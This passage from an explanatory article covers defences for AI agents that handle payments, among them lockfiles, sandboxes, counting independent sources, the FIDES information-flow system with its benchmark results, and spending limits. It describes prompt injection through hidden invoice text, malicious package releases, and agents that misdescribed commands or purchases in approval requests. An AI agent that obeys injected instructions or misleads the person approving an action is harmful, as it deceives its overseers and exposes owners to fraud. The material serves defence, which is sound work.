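*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting to install new releases relies on other people installing the malware first. This is partly right, since FutureSearch discovered the malicious LiteLLM release because it crashed an engineer's computer. But outside researchers noticed the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes, and scanners can examine a new release without anyone using it. If everyone waited a week, scanners would still have that week to check the release.

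Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) notes that attackers can adapt to a waiting period by writing code that stays inactive until the period ends. It adds that waiting does nothing about ordinary programming errors, which may go unnoticed for years.

### Lockfiles, approved lists and sandboxes

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a hash of each file, so that later installations get the same code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration of the risk of not having one. A script for an agent named a package but no version. The package was harmless or missing when anyone reviewed the script, and the attacker could publish a malicious version afterwards. The next run would fetch that version, even though the script hadn't changed.

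A lockfile would have prevented this with almost no extra work. But it can't help with the first installation, and if that version is malicious, the lockfile keeps installing it.

An approved list is a stricter check that lets the agent install only packages somebody has accepted, and only from named indexes. A package name the agent invents is therefore rejected even after an attacker registers it. A person must take time to review each new package the agent needs. Companies often enforce the list through a private mirror, which is their own copy of the parts of an index that they allow.

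A mirror that copies everything offers no such protection. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in the major mirrors of PyPI.

A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files and restricted network access. It limits what malicious code can reach, though it doesn't keep the code out. The same paper found 219 new malicious packages on PyPI in three months, and 94.4 per cent of the malicious packages it analysed attacked during installation. Such code has little to steal if the agent installs and first loads the package in a sandbox that holds no passwords or access keys.

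A sandbox's protection ends when the agent moves the package to a machine with real credentials, or puts real credentials into the sandbox to get its work done. Malicious code that waits until then can still do harm. Blocking network access also breaks legitimate packages that download data during setup, so somebody has to maintain a list of permitted addresses.

### Finding a second source for a fact

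None of these measures applies to a false address in a company register. The agent needs another source that doesn't derive from the register.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the records an agent consults are false. If two sources are independent, both are false in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of cases. If the second always copies the first, the figure stays at 5 per cent. More generally, if q is the chance that a record is false and c is the chance that the second source copies the first,

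P(both false) = q × [c + (1 − c) × q]

With q = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the result is about 2.6 per cent, ten times the figure for independent sources. So an agent that counts agreeing sources without checking where they got their information will be far too confident.

An agent can guard against circular citation by following each citation to its origin and counting origins instead of pages. Ron Stoner's two pages about the 6 Nimmt! championship amounted to one source, and ten websites copying them would have added no evidence. An agent that followed the citations would have reached a single new website, and it could then have looked for the championship on the game publisher's site. These checks take extra searches, and many pages don't list their sources.

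Software that only compares the retrieved texts with each other is a poor substitute. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a checker that looks for suspicious wording, contradictions within and between documents, and passages that differ from the rest. They tested it on four kinds of altered documents, with 15 samples of each.

| Change to the document | Altered samples caught (of 15) |
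|---|---|
| Added an instruction | 15 |
| Added a contradicting statement | 8 |
| Added false qualifications | 3 |
| Swapped a name or number | 0 |

The checker raised at most one false alarm in each test. But a planted false fact is usually a swapped name or number, which leaves no trace in the wording. The samples are small. The researchers also counted a miss even when the search hadn't returned the altered document, so the true detection rates may be somewhat higher.

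Checking an entry's history is easier than finding a second source. Wikipedia's edit history and the company register's list of filings show recent changes. If a supplier's address changed last week, the agent can hold the payment and ask why. This would help with a hijacked company, though it would also delay payments to honest businesses that have moved. It can't help with a new company, which has no history, or with a false statement that has gone uncorrected for a year.

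The agent can also show its reader the source and date of each fact. A restaurant owner learns much less from "address confirmed" than from "address filed three weeks ago by the company itself". Including these details takes no extra work, but it protects only an owner who reads them.

### Keeping data apart from commands

A designer can stop hidden instructions without teaching the model to recognize them, by preventing untrusted text from deciding what the agent does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that does this with labels. It works as follows:

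1. Every piece of data gets a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. The user's request is trusted, while text from a web page isn't.
2. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it under a placeholder name. The main model, which plans the work, sees only the placeholder.
3. The main model can pass the placeholder to another tool, for example to forward an email it hasn't read.
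4. If it needs to know something about the hidden text, it sends a question to a second model that has no tools. The designer can restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction.
5. If the main model opens the hidden text itself, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.
6. Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a fixed policy, such as "no payments on the basis of untrusted text". It blocks any call that breaks the policy.

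An ordinary program makes the final check, so persuasive wording cannot affect the outcome. Data combined from two sources gets the lower of their two trust levels, and only people allowed to read both sources may read it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without its policy check and none succeeded with it. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

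| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the policy check | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the policy check | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In banking, the number of tasks completed fell by nearly half. Many of the failed tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Some other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent.

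Later designs are meant to recover more of the lost work. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that looks for a permitted way forward when a policy blocks an action, such as getting approval for that one action or having a temporary copy of the agent read the untrusted text in isolation. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the system completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks. FIDES was tested on different benchmarks, so these figures don't show how much better the newer system is.

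*Sightline* (2026) addresses how "untrusted" labels tend to spread to data that the untrusted text never influenced. Its method removed more of these unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives, and no attack got past the policy.

Even a perfect separation lets false facts through, because a label records where a statement came from, not whether it is true. Suppose the second model can only answer yes or no when asked whether the address on Harlow Mill's invoice matches the company register. If the register entry is false but matches the invoice, the model correctly answers yes, and that answer is enough to release £8,400. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their design, where an isolated reader can still return a false value of a permitted kind.

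The owner could label the register untrusted, but then the agent could never pay a new supplier based on a lookup. If the owner labels it trusted, the agent will also trust any entry that a fraudster has filed.

### Limits and approvals

Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the loss when every earlier check has failed. An agent that only compares invoices with the register needs no access to the bank account. An agent that pays invoices can have a spending limit and a list of approved payees. The limit should apply to total spending over a period as well as to each payment, because a fraudster who knows that the agent pays up to £1,000 without asking for approval can split £8,400 into nine invoices.

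A person has to approve anything above the limit. Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them, as do Kravchenko and colleagues, but neither group measured how often this happens with agents. Research on older software gives some idea. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of the Android users they studied paid attention to permissions when installing an app. A year later, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt reported that people clicked through about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about website certificates, but only a third of Firefox's.

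Paying an invoice is quite different from installing a game, and an owner may look harder at an £8,400 payment than at a permissions screen. The gap between the two browsers suggests that the design of the request matters too. Owners will probably look more carefully at requests if they get them only for large or unusual actions, rather than for every command.

An attentive person can still approve the wrong thing if the request is misleading. Coding agents have told users that an attacker's command came from a project's maintainer, and a browser agent has asked to click a button without saying that the button was "Buy Now". A safer request shows the exact payee, account and amount, which ordinary software reads from the pending payment instead of from the agent's summary. In Kravchenko and colleagues' design, an approval also covers only that exact action, so the agent can't reuse it for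 another payment.

### The flour invoice again

Suppose the restaurant group adds these checks to its payment agent. The agent looks up suppliers with a tool it installs from npm, and it receives the £8,400 invoice from Harlow Mill Flour Ltd. The table covers the original fraud and three other attacks on the same payment.

| Attack | Checks that it passes | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A new company files a real miller's address | Register lookup, signed extract, separation of data and commands | The company's age raises a doubt, and a call to the real miller settles it |
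| A fraudster hijacks an established supplier's record | Register lookup, company age | Comparison with earlier filings, then a call to the number on an old invoice |
| The invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to skip the lookup | Package checks | Separation of data and commands |
| An attacker publishes a malicious version of the lookup tool | Every check on the supplier | A lockfile or waiting period, with a sandbox to limit the damage if both fail |

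In the original fraud, the phone number has to come from a source the fraudster doesn't control. The number on the invoice would reach the fraudster, and a number on a new website in the company's name might too. The miller's listing in an old trade directory would be a suitable source.

The payment limit is the last safeguard in the first three cases, because the invoice exceeds £1,000 and the agent has to ask the owner. If the agent asks only "supplier confirmed, pay £8,400?", the owner will probably agree. If it also reports that the company is three weeks old and that nobody has spoken to the miller, the owner has a reason to call. The limit may not help against the malicious tool, whose code could steal the bank credentials and make a payment without going through the agent.
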